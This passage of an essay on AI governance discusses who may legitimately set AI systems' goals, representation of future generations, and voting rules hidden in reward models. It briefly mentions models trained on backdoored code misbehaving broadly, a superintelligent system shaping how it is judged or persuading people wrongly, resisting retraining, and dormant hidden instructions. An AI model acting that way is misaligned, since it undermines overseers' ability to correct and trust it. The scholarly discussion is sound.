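Some critics are wary of viatopia, the waystation that MacAskill would aim for. He formally defines it as a society with at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best outcome. In the critics' example, a well-meaning group could seize power with a 20% chance of reaching that threshold, while liberal institutions would certainly reach 45%. The coup has an expected value of only 10% (0.2 × 50%), but it offers the only chance of viatopia. MacAskill could reply that nobody should maximise the chance of crossing a threshold. He also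 wants to prevent AI-enabled coups, so the example is a better objection to his definition than to his advice.

Goldstein and Salib object to the long reflection on more practical grounds. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes about 370 times as large in 200 years, and growth on that scale would transform society before people had finished deliberating. A long pause might therefore require governments to block growth, space settlement or AI development. If the long reflection only means the debate that liberal societies already have, Goldstein and Salib don't see what new process its supporters are proposing.

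They accept that democracy would need changes. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could create enough systems to form a majority. They suggest capping AI systems' share of the total vote, or denying votes to systems that only carry out a human's wishes. Even defenders of existing institutions would therefore have to redesign the electorate, and someone would need the authority to do that.

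### The case for developers as authors

Companies could argue that the people who build a model are best placed to write its goals. In his talk at Yale Law School, Joe Carlsmith explains what a small team can do well, but he doesn't use this to defend the company's authority.

One advantage is coherence. In a large company, separate teams may shape different parts of a model's behaviour. When they put everything in one document, its writers can see where two commitments conflict. Collective Constitutional AI, by contrast, left the model to resolve conflicts between the public's principles.

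People who write rules for an AI also need to know how training turns words into behaviour. Carlsmith warns that a model will often obey strict rules and perform worse as a result, because the rules cover less than the model already understands about ordinary morality. When researchers trained models to write code with malicious backdoors, the models began to behave badly in unrelated situations too, possibly because a model infers what kind of person would write such code and then acts like that person. Few members of the public would foresee this when drafting a rule.

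A small team can also work quickly. It can reword a sentence, train a model and see what changes. Carlsmith describes Anthropic's process as "pretty informal", with an ordinary company hierarchy and people who make the final decisions.

These are good reasons to let developers draft a specification, but weaker reasons to let them decide what it should require. Parliaments employ professional drafters to make laws consistent, but legislators decide what those laws require.

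Carlsmith says that making rapid choices on thin evidence is "not remotely acceptable" as a way to create the values of powerful AI systems. He would rather have elected governments oversee AI constitutions than rely on "something like a focus group", because he thinks ordinary lawmaking is the most tested way to express what the public wants. But he doesn't want any government to have sole control, since that would invite tyranny. Competition between companies helps less than it might, because by his count there are only three or four leading developers.

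### Replies from supporters of public authorship

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that a company's constitution for its AI model leaves two problems unsolved. The first is opacity, since people can read which principles the model should follow but can't learn from them why it reached a particular decision. The second is that no political community backs the text, so the company is asking everyone to trust it with political choices.

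Abiri proposes that a country's citizens draft an AI constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultation. The law would then require, or strongly encourage, developers to train every frontier model operating in that country on it. The proposal includes AI courts, which could settle disputes about what the constitution means. A Lawfare article notes that no independent body does this for companies' AI constitutions.

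Abiri calls this a thought experiment and assumes that training on a constitution works as developers claim. That is a large assumption, since the researchers who trained a model on the public's principles had no way to check whether its outputs followed them.

Abiri (2026) is closer to the critics' view in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, arguing that legitimacy depends on whether people recognise power as rightful, and that good performance doesn't guarantee that they will. Social media companies gave people many more ways to speak and organise, but still faced a crisis over why a few firms should set the rules.

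Abiri therefore wants AI rules to come from institutions that people already regard as entitled to make them, such as legislatures, public agencies or regulators that supervise industry codes. Assemblies could contribute, but existing institutions would adopt the rules, give reasons for them and offer a credible way to challenge decisions.

A problem with relying on recognition is that people can accept power for bad reasons. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that in China, legal form alone, without protected rights or independent courts, raised perceived legitimacy, even for online censorship. A long-lived AI system that shaped people's opinions might win acceptance just as easily.

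In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling offer a test that depends less on what people believe. They argue that a system's behaviour should be justifiable to the people it affects, who have different values. They understand alignment as the fair treatment of claims, and they hold that the right principles are those a fair process would produce. They also argue that following human intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, gives a system too little guidance when it affects several parties.

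This gives participation a clearer purpose, because people often know their own claims better than officials do. But a legislature that heard from every affected group might also be fair, so the argument is stronger against a company writing the goals alone than against a parliament writing them. Gabriel also co-wrote the legal alignment proposal with 16 others, so he evidently thinks the two approaches can work together.

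| Position | Where authority comes from | What happens to the specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Himmelreich | More democratic administrative and executive bodies | Public bodies oversee it, without mass participation |
| Kolt and colleagues | Accountable lawmaking | The law sets a minimum |
| Goldstein and Salib | Better results over time | Elected governments and markets adapt to AI |
| Gabriel and Keeling | A fair process that people with different values could accept | Principles balance the claims of those affected |
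| Abiri | Public recognition of the rules as the community's own | A publicly adopted text binds developers |

### Who authorises the first process

Before an assembly on AI goals can meet, somebody has to choose its size, members and agenda. The political theorist Jon Elster examined this problem in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995). An assembly can't convene itself or decide how to select its own members, so an earlier authority has to do both, and often it is the authority people want to replace.

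Elster's examples include Philadelphia in 1787 and Paris in 1789. Congress asked the Philadelphia delegates only to revise the Articles of Confederation, but they wrote a new constitution. Louis XVI summoned the Estates General, whose members turned it into a National Assembly and claimed authority over him.

A company that convenes an assembly on its own model is in a similar position to the king, but has more power over the outcome. The delegates in Philadelphia and Paris could exceed their instructions because enough other people accepted what they did. An assembly that disagrees with a developer can't train the model itself, so the developer makes the final decision unless a law or contract removes that power.

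A legislature could convene the assembly instead of the company, which would remove the company's conflict of interest. This is a good reason to prefer Abiri's familiar institutions. But using a legislature doesn't fully solve the founding problem, because legislatures also had founders, many of whom excluded most of the population.

Later approval can repair some of the damage. State conventions could have rejected the American constitution, and their consent gave it an authority that the Philadelphia delegates lacked. A first assembly on AI could have a small task, such as proposing rules for a second assembly, and a referendum could likewise accept or reject those rules. The first assembly should have no power to make any goal permanent, because a flawed beginning does less harm if later steps can undo it.

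### Users, a nation or humanity

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone affected by a decision. For a widely used model, that could mean almost everybody, and Himmelreich points out that the society living under AI is global. A narrower principle would include only people forced to obey the decision.

Users are the easiest group for companies to consult, because companies can ask them questions inside the product. But users are a poor substitute for everyone affected. A job applicant who has never used an employer's AI system may miss out on an interview because it ranked them low.

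A nation can make binding law, which a group of users can't, but it can be hard to decide which nation's law applies. Suppose a company in California runs a model on servers in Ireland, and a user in India asks it to write about someone in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues say the answer could depend on the location of the developer, the servers, the user or the affected person. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose which location counts.

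Tech Policy Press' proposal would have a council of 100 Americans choose AI constitutions, and the federal government would require developers to train on them to win its contracts. Developers could refuse, but few would want to lose the business, and large firms and nonprofits would probably prefer models that met the same standard. This is a clever way to give these constitutions some force without ordering companies to use them. But if developers sold the same models abroad, foreign users would be affected by the choices of a council on which they had no seat. Carlsmith has a similar worry about relying on American democracy alone.

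Humanity has no legislature, and Abiri doubts that many countries would recognise a single global text as their own. For models used worldwide, Abiri suggests that national or municipal bodies write basic rules and that other places add local ones.

Which public should decide probably depends on the clause. Users can choose a model's tone for themselves, and a country can reasonably decide how models should handle its elections. A clause that made a system everywhere resist retraining would affect everyone, including people not yet born, so no single company or country has a good claim to adopt it.

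### When consultation becomes participation-washing

Technology companies have used "democratizing AI" to describe things that involve no collective decision. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* explains that the phrase can mean giving more people access to AI or spreading its benefits, whereas democracy requires a fair and equal procedure for deciding public questions.

A company may learn something useful by consulting people who have no power over its decisions, and doing so isn't dishonest in itself. It becomes participation-washing when the company uses the consultation to claim an authority that participants had no power to give or withhold.

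Abiri calls a similar practice "legitimacy-washing" and lists "ceremonies of consultation without voice" as one of its signs. Abiri wants institutions to avoid it through credible representation, public proceedings, and a duty to adopt recommendations or justify refusing them. Good procedure still has limits. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, can make those decisions less arbitrary but can't justify how much power Meta has over public speech.

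OpenAI's 2025 survey met part of this standard because the company gave reasons for refusing or postponing changes. But the company had no duty to give reasons, and participants couldn't appeal. The survey can fairly be called research, but describing the resulting Model Spec as the public's choice would be participation-washing.

A developer could make the public's influence easier to measure by publishing its own draft and planned changes before consulting anyone. If ten clauses changed after a consultation but staff had already planned nine of those changes, participants could claim credit for only one.

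### Authorising what people cannot understand

All of these positions assume that people can judge what they are approving. People may not be able to judge a superintelligent AI, because it would be far more capable than any human.

One response would be to let such systems complete tasks while people go on governing, though the two may be hard to keep separate. The town's groundwater system begins with a task, but after it has spent fifty years deciding which farms get water, residents might reasonably say that it governs them.

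In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026), Rost asks whether people could keep legitimate control of a superintelligent system that had some governing power. Rost assumes favourable conditions, in which the system has a limited mandate and at least tries to fulfil it, human institutions can suspend it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it.

People often accept authorities they don't fully understand. Most voters couldn't follow a central bank's models, but they can see the inflation rate, politicians can question the bank's leaders, and a government can eventually appoint new ones.

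Secrecy can also make an authority hard to understand. Some American judges have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and its developer kept its workings secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in 2016, but required warnings about its limits. Disclosure would have solved the secrecy problem, but it would not help with a superintelligent system if people couldn't follow its reasoning.

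People might still judge such a system by its record. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy, and bases it on the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have. But a very capable system could change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also influence the measures people use to judge it.

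Safeguards that normally back each other up might then fail together. Suppose three independent checks each have a 70% chance of catching a serious mistake. The chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three depend on the same overseers understanding the same reasoning, the chance could be as high as 30%.

Rost finds structural failures on four of six tests of good government. Better design might solve two of them, by limiting the system's scope and making sure society could cope if it failed. The other two, that citizens couldn't assess the system's reasons and that it would dominate them, require new political theory. Domination exists whenever someone has uncontrolled power over other people, even if they use it kindly. Rost considers only one system, and accepts that several with different goals might check one another.

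It seems to follow that people can authorise a system they don't understand, provided they can check its results and withdraw their permission. Superior knowledge doesn't remove the need for permission. Rost notes that the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that it does.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that a superintelligent adviser could propose policies and defend them in public, with no special power to impose them. They suspect it would struggle to persuade people of unusual ideals. But a system that argued better than any human would be at least as worrying, because it could win people's consent even when it was wrong.

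### Evidence that would favour each side

Researchers could have a company, a legislature and a citizens' assembly each approve the same specification, then ask people who dislike the text how willing they are to accept it. If the assembly's approval clearly raised acceptance and the legislature's didn't, that would support the case for participation. If both raised it equally, Himmelreich's claim that participation is redundant would look stronger. Respondents would need an accurate account of each body's power, because otherwise the experiment might only measure how well participation-washing works.

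The case for legal alignment depends partly on how often the law settles hard questions. If lawyers reviewed 1,000 difficult requests to an AI system and agreed on what the law required in 900 of them, an assembly would have little left to decide. If they agreed on only 300, the developer would need another source of authority for the rest. There is also less need for a new institution if elected governments regularly update AI rules before systems become hard to replace.

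Developers' claim to coherence is also testable. A company could train one model on its own long constitution and another on a public text of similar length that professional drafters had edited for consistency. If the second model behaved just as consistently, coherence would no longer be a reason for the company to choose the content.

For more capable systems, researchers could hide serious mistakes in a model's advice and measure how many its human overseers catch, with and without help from other models, repeating the test as models improve. People could reasonably go on authorising systems that know more than they do as long as overseers kept finding most of the mistakes. If overseers began to miss most of them, even a large majority for handing over decisions would give the system little legitimacy, because voters would have no reliable way to learn that they had chosen badly.

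## Whether people who do not yet exist can be represented

Even a well-informed vote on an AI system's goals includes only living people. Commissioners, trustees and AI stand-ins are supposed to speak for those born later. But some political theorists, including several who want governments to do much more for later generations, say that nobody can represent a person who doesn't exist yet.

### Authorisation and accountability

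Most modern discussions start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin defined representing people as making them "present again" and treated two formal links as central. Authorisation is how a representative gets the position, for example by winning an election. Accountability lets the people represented punish a representative who ignores them, or at least demand an explanation.

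Someone born in 2070 cannot elect a proxy in 2026 or vote out one who gets things wrong, the way Bristol's voters dropped Burke. A proxy can leave future people a written explanation, but they will read it long after the decision has taken effect.

Pitkin also described three less formal kinds of representation, in which representatives resemble the people they represent, win their acceptance as a symbol, or act in their interests. Nobody knows what people in 2070 will be like, so nobody can check whether a proxy resembles them, and they can't yet accept one as a symbol. A proxy can at least try to act in their interests.

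More recent theories relax the formal requirements. The Blog of the APA's *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), published by the American Philosophical Association, lists three ways in which someone might still count as a representative:

- A relevant audience, such as a court or an international organisation, recognises them as one.
- They share interests with the people they represent, as today's young people may with the next generation.
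- They are independent and expert enough to act as those people would in the same circumstances.

A commissioner for future generations might qualify in any of these ways. But recognition is a weak test if the developer that appoints the proxy is also the audience whose recognition counts. According to the same post, the philosopher Anja Karnein worries that representatives may use future people to advance their own agenda, since future people can't contradict them.

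Some theorists hold that representatives partly create the group they speak for. A politician who claims to speak for "working families", for example, helps to turn scattered households into a political group. In *The Semi-Future Democracy* (Campos, 2024), the political philosopher Andre Santos Campos thinks these theories stretch the concept of representation too far. He argues that representatives can create a group this way only if their claim is about real people who can accept or reject it. Otherwise, they can give the group any characteristics they like, and owe their duties to something they made up. In the Welsh commissioner's report, an imaginary ten-year-old called Ameerah praises his strategy in lines written by his office.

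People alive today were once future people, so Campos also asks whether medieval landlords governed us and whether dictators who spoke about their nation's future represented us. His students often disagree about such questions, even when they all seem to accept that the living have duties to later generations.

### Two specifications, two sets of people

A proxy's most obvious job is to stop living people from harming later generations. The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, casts doubt on whether most long-term choices harm anyone in particular.

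The town whose AI system manages its groundwater for a century could specify fast pumping, which would attract farms and new residents, or slow pumping, which would keep the town small. The choice affects who moves in, who meets whom and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later would be a different person. Suppose half the children in the first generation would have been born whichever specification was chosen. A child in the next generation can exist under both specifications only if both parents do. If couples form at random, at most 25% of the second generation would exist under both, about 6% of the third and 0.4% of the fourth.

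By 2126 the town that pumped fast is short of water. Its residents have lives that are worth living but hard, say 60 on a scale of 100. If the town had pumped slowly, different people would live there, and their lives would score 80. A woman with a dry well can't truthfully say that slow pumping would have made her better off, because she would never have been born.

It is unclear whether anyone has wronged the woman, but the Blog of the APA suggests that most philosophers think this problem can be overcome. One solution gives rights to whoever turns out to live in the town, rather than to particular individuals. Another measures harm against a threshold, so fast pumping harms the woman if it leaves her with less water than anyone ought to have, whatever the alternative would have been.

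Campos rejects both as accounts of rights. A will can leave money to an unborn grandchild, and somebody may then have a duty to look after it, but nobody has a right to it yet. Against the threshold view, he imagines a generation that obeys a ban on using up resources, which run out anyway, so later people are badly off even though that generation did nothing wrong. He then imagines another that does wrong by breaking the ban, but the resources last and nobody is left badly off. He finds it odd to say that either generation has harmed later people. Still, he accepts that the living could have moral responsibilities towards the future that don't depend on future people having rights.

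A proxy can represent future people on that basis. Whoever lives here in 2126 will need water under either specification, and that need is a reason against fast pumping even if no individual could complain about the pumping. Similarly, a safety inspector can condemn a new school before any pupils have enrolled.

But the proxy can't choose between fast and slow pumping by asking what future residents would want. If the people born under fast pumping are glad to be alive, they may be glad that the town chose it, and the people born under slow pumping may feel the same about slow pumping. This resembles Baumann's Red and Blue problem, except that here the choice changes who exists as well as what they believe.

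Unlike an empty aquifer, a long-lived AI system is also still acting after later people are born. Suppose that in 2090 it refuses to let a resident challenge his water ration. He already exists and would be better off if he could challenge it, so the non-identity problem doesn't excuse the refusal. A proxy in 2026 can therefore ask for a system that treats future people properly, whoever they turn out to be, and lets them correct it when it doesn't.

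### Who counts as affected

The all-affected principle seems to give future people a direct claim to representation, because a specification meant to last a century will affect people born during that century. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, describe the principle's appeal as straightforward simplicity.

It is much harder to say which people would be affected, because fast and slow pumping would affect different populations. The principle is supposed to identify who should take part in the decision, but nobody can identify the people affected until the decision is made.

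Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle covers interests that a decision actually affects, probably affects or possibly affects. Each answer causes a problem in the town. If only actual effects count, residents have to know the result before they can decide who votes. If probable effects count, whoever estimates the probabilities controls the list of voters. If possible effects count, the list includes both populations, at least one of which will never exist.

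The political theorist Robert Goodin took the last option furthest in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. In *Representing the Future*, Campos (2020) quotes his view that those with a stake could be "virtually everyone in all possible and future worlds". *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this broad reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of deciding who belongs to a group of decision-makers.

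In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model*, Tännsjö avoids the difficulty by denying that the living can affect people several generations away, beyond what ordinary concern for close descendants already covers. If so, the all affected principle doesn't require anyone to include those people in decisions. The denial is hard to accept when a decision sets up an AI system that will ration their water.

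The narrower principle counts only people whom a decision binds or coerces. It suits long-lived AI systems better, because residents in 2090 will be subject to the system whoever they are. But they will be subject to it in 2090, so the principle mainly supports giving them power over it then, and gives less support to appointing a proxy for them now.

### Considering future people without representing them

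Future people may not need representatives. In *Future generations in democracy* (Jensen, 2015), Karsten Klint Jensen asks what genuine representation would add to ordinary democracy with some supporting institutions. He thinks its defenders overlook that it violates political equality, may distort deliberation and undermines autonomy. For instance, a proxy with a vote on a council that sets an AI system's goals would be one more living person with power over the others, and the future people the proxy speaks for would not have granted that power. Jensen thinks what matters is impartial deliberation that gives enough weight to the interests of everyone affected.

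This avoids any false claim to a mandate. But it depends on the living being willing to deliberate impartially, and they often have reasons not to. Jensen calls a related difficulty "the Münchhausen problem of motivation", after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Short-sighted people would have to create the institutions meant to cure their short-sightedness. The problem is just as serious for proposals to reserve seats for future generations, since the living would have to create those too.

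Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, explains why she expects either approach to fall short. She separates two failures:

- Misrepresentation is getting future people's interests wrong, through ignorance, bias or opportunism. A proxy might insist that people in 2076 will want AI companions banned because the proxy dislikes them.
- Negligence is failing to give those interests proper weight. A committee might accept that fast pumping will ruin later farmers and choose it anyway, because slow pumping would cost its own members money.

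Future people aren't there to object when someone misdescribes their interests. Living people can object in public, even if nobody listens, but there is no such check on whether a claim made for future people is authentic. Future people also have no names or faces, so their losses seem abstract and rarely arouse much sympathy.

Maija Setälä thinks well-run citizens' assemblies can correct many mistakes about the future because members hear from experts and from people with different views. She is less confident that assemblies can correct negligence. If most members benefit from a decision that burdens later generations, discussion may strengthen their shared bias. So she would include several representatives of future generations in an assembly and let them talk among themselves before joining the others. Having several is sensible because people in later generations will disagree with one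 another, and a single spokesperson would make them seem unanimous.

The end of Israel's commission shows how hard it can be to tell the two failures apart. Setälä reports that the Knesset officially abolished it because of doubts about whether the commissioner could legitimately represent future generations. She suspects the real reason may have been that some of his views went against strong present interests.

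Some philosophers writing about climate policy argue that any proxies for future generations should be people whom those generations would probably accept if they could. They compare this to medicine, where a relative may consent for an unconscious patient but has to decide based on what the patient would have wanted. They conclude that proxies should have experience similar to what later people will face and be motivated to help them. Because anyone can pretend to care, and shared experience tends to produce empathy, they would select people whom climate change has already harmed. Such people might prefer quick relief to long-term prevention, but some measures, such as reducing inequality, would serve both. The proxies also wouldn't have to balance present and future interests, because the institution would be designed to do that.

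The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's old objection applies here: saying that people would have agreed to something fair adds nothing to saying that it is fair. Even so, the two requirements give an appointments panel something to look for. For an AI specification, the panel might choose people whom automated systems have already treated badly, such as disabled applicants whom an employer's system rejected, because they know what it is like to have nobody to appeal to. But nobody can say that life under an AI system fifty years from now will feel much as it does today, whereas a flood in 2076 will feel much like a flood now.

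### Living children as a link to the future

Campos denies that anyone can represent future persons, but he thinks democracies can protect many of their interests by representing children, who already exist. Children have a present interest in their own later lives, including in growing up to be full citizens. A child born in 2044 will have the same interest at birth as a child born in 2026. If each government represents the children of its own time, the child born in 2044 benefits indirectly from what the government owed the child born in 2026.

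Everyone who will be over 50 in 2076 is already alive, so a specification that lasts fifty years will govern many people who do not need an imaginary stand-in.

The link between generations can also produce objections before the harm occurs. Suppose that from 2026 the town has a hundred years of water at the fast rate, and everyone lives to 84. A child born in 2026 dies in 2110, before the water runs out. The first children who will live to see it run out are born in about 2043, when 83% of the water is left, so the town can still change course for their sake. But if the specification had made the pumping goal permanent in 2040, nobody with a personal interest in objecting would have been born in time. Campos's approach therefore works well for goals that people can revise but badly for value lock-in.

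The philosopher Tim Mulgan describes a harder case. One generation builds a bomb that will go off two generations later, and hides it so well that the generation in between never finds out. The middle generation can't have a duty to disarm a bomb it doesn't know about, so an argument based only on duties between neighbouring generations can't show that building it is wrong. A secret instruction that activates in an AI system after a century would raise the same problem. Campos replies that the secrecy itself affects the middle generation, because it withholds information that matters to their relationship with the next one. He is right about that, but his reply seems to miss the main objection to the bomb, which is that it will kill people.

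### Future interests and future values

Pitkin wrote that for Burke, interest had "an objective, impersonal, unattached reality". On that view, a representative can work out what is in people's interest without asking them. This is plausible for clean water, which people will need whatever they believe, but much less plausible for moral views, which people in 2076 will form for themselves. Setälä similarly distinguishes claims about universally acceptable goals, such as maintaining a living environment, from claims about disputable ones, such as maintaining certain cultural values.

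A proxy could use the distinction to sort the clauses of a specification. The examples here are invented:

| Clause the proxy might ask for | What the proxy has to assume | How safe the assumption is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the town's water safe to drink | People will still need water | Very safe |
| Let a later majority have the system retrained | People will want some control over what governs them | Fairly safe |
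| Put farm jobs before river wildlife | How people will rank two things they may both want | Risky |
| Never help a dying person to end their life | Which side people will take on a disputed moral question | Little better than a guess |

Even the assumption that future people will need water has exceptions. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) mentions population estimates that allow for digital minds, which wouldn't need to drink. For the next century, though, the assumption seems safe.

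The third row causes more trouble in practice because much of a specification is trade-offs. A proxy may know that later people will need both water and work, but not how much of one they would give up for the other. So a proxy who helps write goals soon has to move from interests to values, where they have no special knowledge and no mandate. It seems reasonable to let a proxy insist on a short list of basic needs and only advise on the rest.

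A proxy who guards the power to revise the goals, like one of Thompson's trustees, depends mainly on the second row. Wanting control is also a value, and a later society might prefer to live by a fixed text, which it could do by leaving the power unused. If the system were locked, though, a society that wanted to change it would have no way to do so. A tyrant could also use the power, so the proxy would have to care about who can revise the goals as well as whether anyone can.

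Schmidt and Barrett reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They suggest that, because people can predict so little, it is better to make institutions "better at getting better", for example through experiments and learning, than to draw up a blueprint for the distant future. A proxy who took this advice would spend less time arguing for particular goals and more time asking how anyone would find out that the goals were wrong.

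### What could settle the dispute

Researchers could test Jensen's claim that consideration is enough. In the Japanese experiment described earlier, groups chose the sustainable sum much more often when one member spoke for later groups. Researchers could add groups that have no spokesperson but are told to consider later groups' interests. If these groups chose the sustainable sum as often as those with a spokesperson, a representative would seem to add little. If they chose it far less often, a representative might be worth having despite the three drawbacks Jensen identifies.

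Setälä's worry about negligence could also be tested by having several assemblies discuss the same long-term measure, with each told a different annual cost per household (nothing, £50 or £500). If support fell sharply as the cost rose, even with representatives of future generations in the room, good discussion would not be enough to prevent negligence.

Researchers could ask some people whether they accept a proxy who spoke for them before they were born. Shlomo Shoham's term as Israel's commissioner ended in 2006, and people born the following year are now adults. Researchers could show them his opinions on bills beside his opponents' arguments, without saying which was which, and ask which advice had served them better. The answers would be useful evidence about how well such offices judge later people's interests, but they wouldn't authorise Shoham after the fact. Campos points out that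 people can accept or reject old claims about them only once they belong to the present.

Other parts of the dispute don't depend on evidence. Two people could agree about how every proxy has performed and still disagree about whether representation requires authorisation. They could also agree about who would be born under each specification and still disagree about whether a choice can wrong someone who owes their existence to it. Developers don't have to wait for philosophers to settle either question, but they should be careful about what they claim. A company whose drafters thought hard about later generations can truthfully say so, but if it says those generations had a representative, it is claiming consent they haven't given.

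## Whether preferences can be combined across people and across time

Even if everyone accepted a proxy as truly representing people born later, a developer would still need a rule for combining the proxy's wishes with those of living people. This problem, aggregation, is the last of Baum's three questions. Economists have studied such rules for more than 70 years, and many of their best-known results are proofs that no rule can do everything people want it to. Some of these proofs pose serious problems for long-lived AI systems, but others have little practical effect.

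### Arrow's theorem and the case for using voting theory

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that would turn people's rankings of several options into one ranking for the group. He wanted it to meet four conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- The group's ranking covers every option and contains no cycles, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
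- If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- The group's choice between A and B depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of C.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions, meaning that one person's preferences decide the group's, whatever anyone else wants.

Voting rules usually break the last condition. In the town with the groundwater system, fast pumping wins on first choices. If slow pumping turned out to be illegal, its 35 supporters would switch to steady pumping, which would win by 55 to 45. The group's choice between fast and steady pumping would change even though nobody had changed their mind about those two options.

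Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain that giving up this condition makes many rules available, but those rules often disagree. In their example, 23 people rank three options: four choose ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
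| Instant runoff | Remove the option with the fewest first places and count again | A, by 12 to 11 |
| Ranked pairs | Compare options two at a time and, if the majorities form a cycle, ignore the narrowest | B |

Conitzer and colleagues still want developers to use social choice theory, the study of rules for combining preferences. They expect it to make AI systems fairer, more accurate on questions of fact, and more widely accepted. Developers can't use the theory to determine which rule is best, but they can use it to see what they give up with each one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats results like Arrow's as suggestive rather than decisive for AI training, which seems right. Such results are a reason to choose a rule openly rather than to give up on combining preferences.

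### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers who train a reward model on people's comparisons are using a voting rule, often without meaning to. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, explains that the standard training method behaves like a Borda count. If the method has unlimited data and can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by their average chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative. In the town, steady pumping beats fast with 55% of residents and slow with 65%, for an average of 60%. Fast and slow pumping each average 45%, so the reward model would favour steady pumping.

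A Borda count tends to reward compromises that few people strongly oppose, and critics say this favours bland answers. Some developers first replace people's conflicting labels with the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule to one that counts head-to-head wins, even though it looks like routine data cleaning. In the example with 23 people, each option wins one contest, so the three options would tie.

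Near-duplicate answers can also change the winner. Suppose 55 people prefer answer A to answer B and 45 prefer B, so A wins. Now add a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below B. A still wins an average of 55% of its comparisons, but B wins 45% against A and 100% against the paraphrase, for an average of 72.5%. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models produce paraphrases easily, so this could happen often. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but somebody must decide when two answers count as similar.

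A reward model can score one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other. It scores a huge number of answers with one limited set of parameters, so improving its score for one answer can make its score for another less accurate. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat the principles in an AI constitution as voters. Earlier researchers had shown that a simple reward model can score an answer above one that is both more helpful and less toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the same error can occur in somewhat richer models, including small neural networks.

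A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. A reward model represents answers A, B and C as (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The only voter cares twice as much about the second number as about the first, and so slightly prefers C to B. If the model's total weight is limited, training puts nearly all of it on the first number, because that clearly separates A from the other two. The model then ranks C below B. With several voters, disagreement can limit the weights in a similar way.

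Hollender and Kraiczy also found a partial remedy. In an idealised setting, a simple reward model respects unanimous preferences if the training comparisons cover every direction evenly and the differences between answers are all the same size, though it can still contradict a majority. The proofs show that these failures can happen but not how often they do. Developers could easily check whether their reward model reverses any unanimous preferences.

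### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons also give little information about how much people care. Suppose 60 people value answer A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while 40 value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40, but its average value is 0.36, compared with 0.70 for B.

Real choices are less predictable. People who barely prefer one answer will often pick the other, so the share of votes carries some information about how strongly people feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much a training method can still lose, using the worst-case ratio of the best possible average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers.

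The result depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one about 99% of the time. At that β, with one comparison per person, every method has a worst case in which people could have had about 2.5 times the benefit they got. When β is large, the worst case for standard reward learning is at least about twice as bad as that of the best possible method. It can be far worse when training also has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as it usually does.

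An alternative called Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. In the example with 23 people, it would give A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. A chatbot can easily vary its answers like this, but a random choice is harder to defend for a decision that a town makes only once.

Developers could also ask each person to make more than one comparison. With only one per person, they can't tell a public that doesn't care from one that is bitterly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how different kinds of preference are spread across a population.

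### Patient and impatient people

People who want the same things may still have different discount factors, meaning they differ in how much less they value a benefit that comes later. A factor of 0.9 reduces a benefit's value by 10% for each year of delay, and a factor of 0.5 halves it.

Suppose a group of two can have 10 units of a shared benefit in year 5 or 13 units in year 6. The patient member has a discount factor of 0.9, the impatient member has one of 0.5, and the group weights their views equally.

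| | 10 units in year 5 | 13 units in year 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient member, today | 5.90 | 6.91 |
| Impatient member, today | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| **Group average, today** | **3.11** | **3.56** |
| Patient member, in year 5 | 10 | 11.7 |
| Impatient member, in year 5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| **Group average, in year 5** | **10** | **9.1** |

Today the group plans to wait, but when year 5 arrives it takes the 10 units, even though the patient member has always wanted to wait and the impatient member never has. The group's choice changes because the impatient member hardly cares about either option today, so the patient member's preference decides. By year 5 the impatient member cares a great deal, and their preference for taking the 10 units prevails.

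An AI system that averaged people's wishes again each year could repeatedly abandon its earlier plans. For example, it might plan to save groundwater for 2060, then pump it out in 2059.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that the problem goes well beyond simple averages. They made these assumptions:

- The group chooses one stream of benefits that everyone shares, over more than two periods.
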